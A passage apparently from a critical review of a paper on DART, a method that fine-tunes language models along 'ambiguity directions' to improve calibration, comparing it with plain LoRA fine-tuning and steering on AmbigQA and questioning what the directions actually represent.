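| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
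| Plain LoRA fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning itself. Plain LoRA lowers the calibration error by 0.416, which is 92% of DART's 0.453 reduction. The ambiguity directions do better than random ones, so their content seems to matter, but the three fine-tuned versions are almost equally useful for decisions. DART's answers also overlap slightly less with the accepted answers than plain LoRA's.

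The original model was so overconfident that almost any reduction in its confidence would have improved its calibration. Its answers exactly matched an accepted answer 42.6% of the time, so a calibration error of 0.543 implies an average confidence of about 97%, assuming it was overconfident throughout. Lowering its confidence equally on every question would remove much of this error without tracking ambiguity.

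Plain fine-tuning may also have taught the model something about ambiguity. When an AmbigQA question had several readings, the researchers trained on one answer for each reading and weighted those answers equally. This rewards a model for spreading its probability over the readings, with or without an ambiguity direction.

The paper's main tests are MMLU and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. DART had a lower calibration error than plain LoRA on both tests across models of different families and sizes. But both are multiple-choice tests with one correct option per question, so they don't test ambiguity. The improvement suggests that the directions may represent something more general, such as uncertainty or difficulty. Nikas and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate ambiguity from either, and that DART's success doesn't prove they have found a representation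 of ambiguity.

The AmbigQA results for DART pool ambiguous and clear questions, so they can't show whether DART lowers confidence on the ambiguous ones. Comparing each ambiguous question with its clarified versions, using the controls described earlier, would test this more directly. If DART teaches a model to use ambiguity, the gap in confidence between ambiguous and clarified questions should be wider after DART than after plain fine-tuning.
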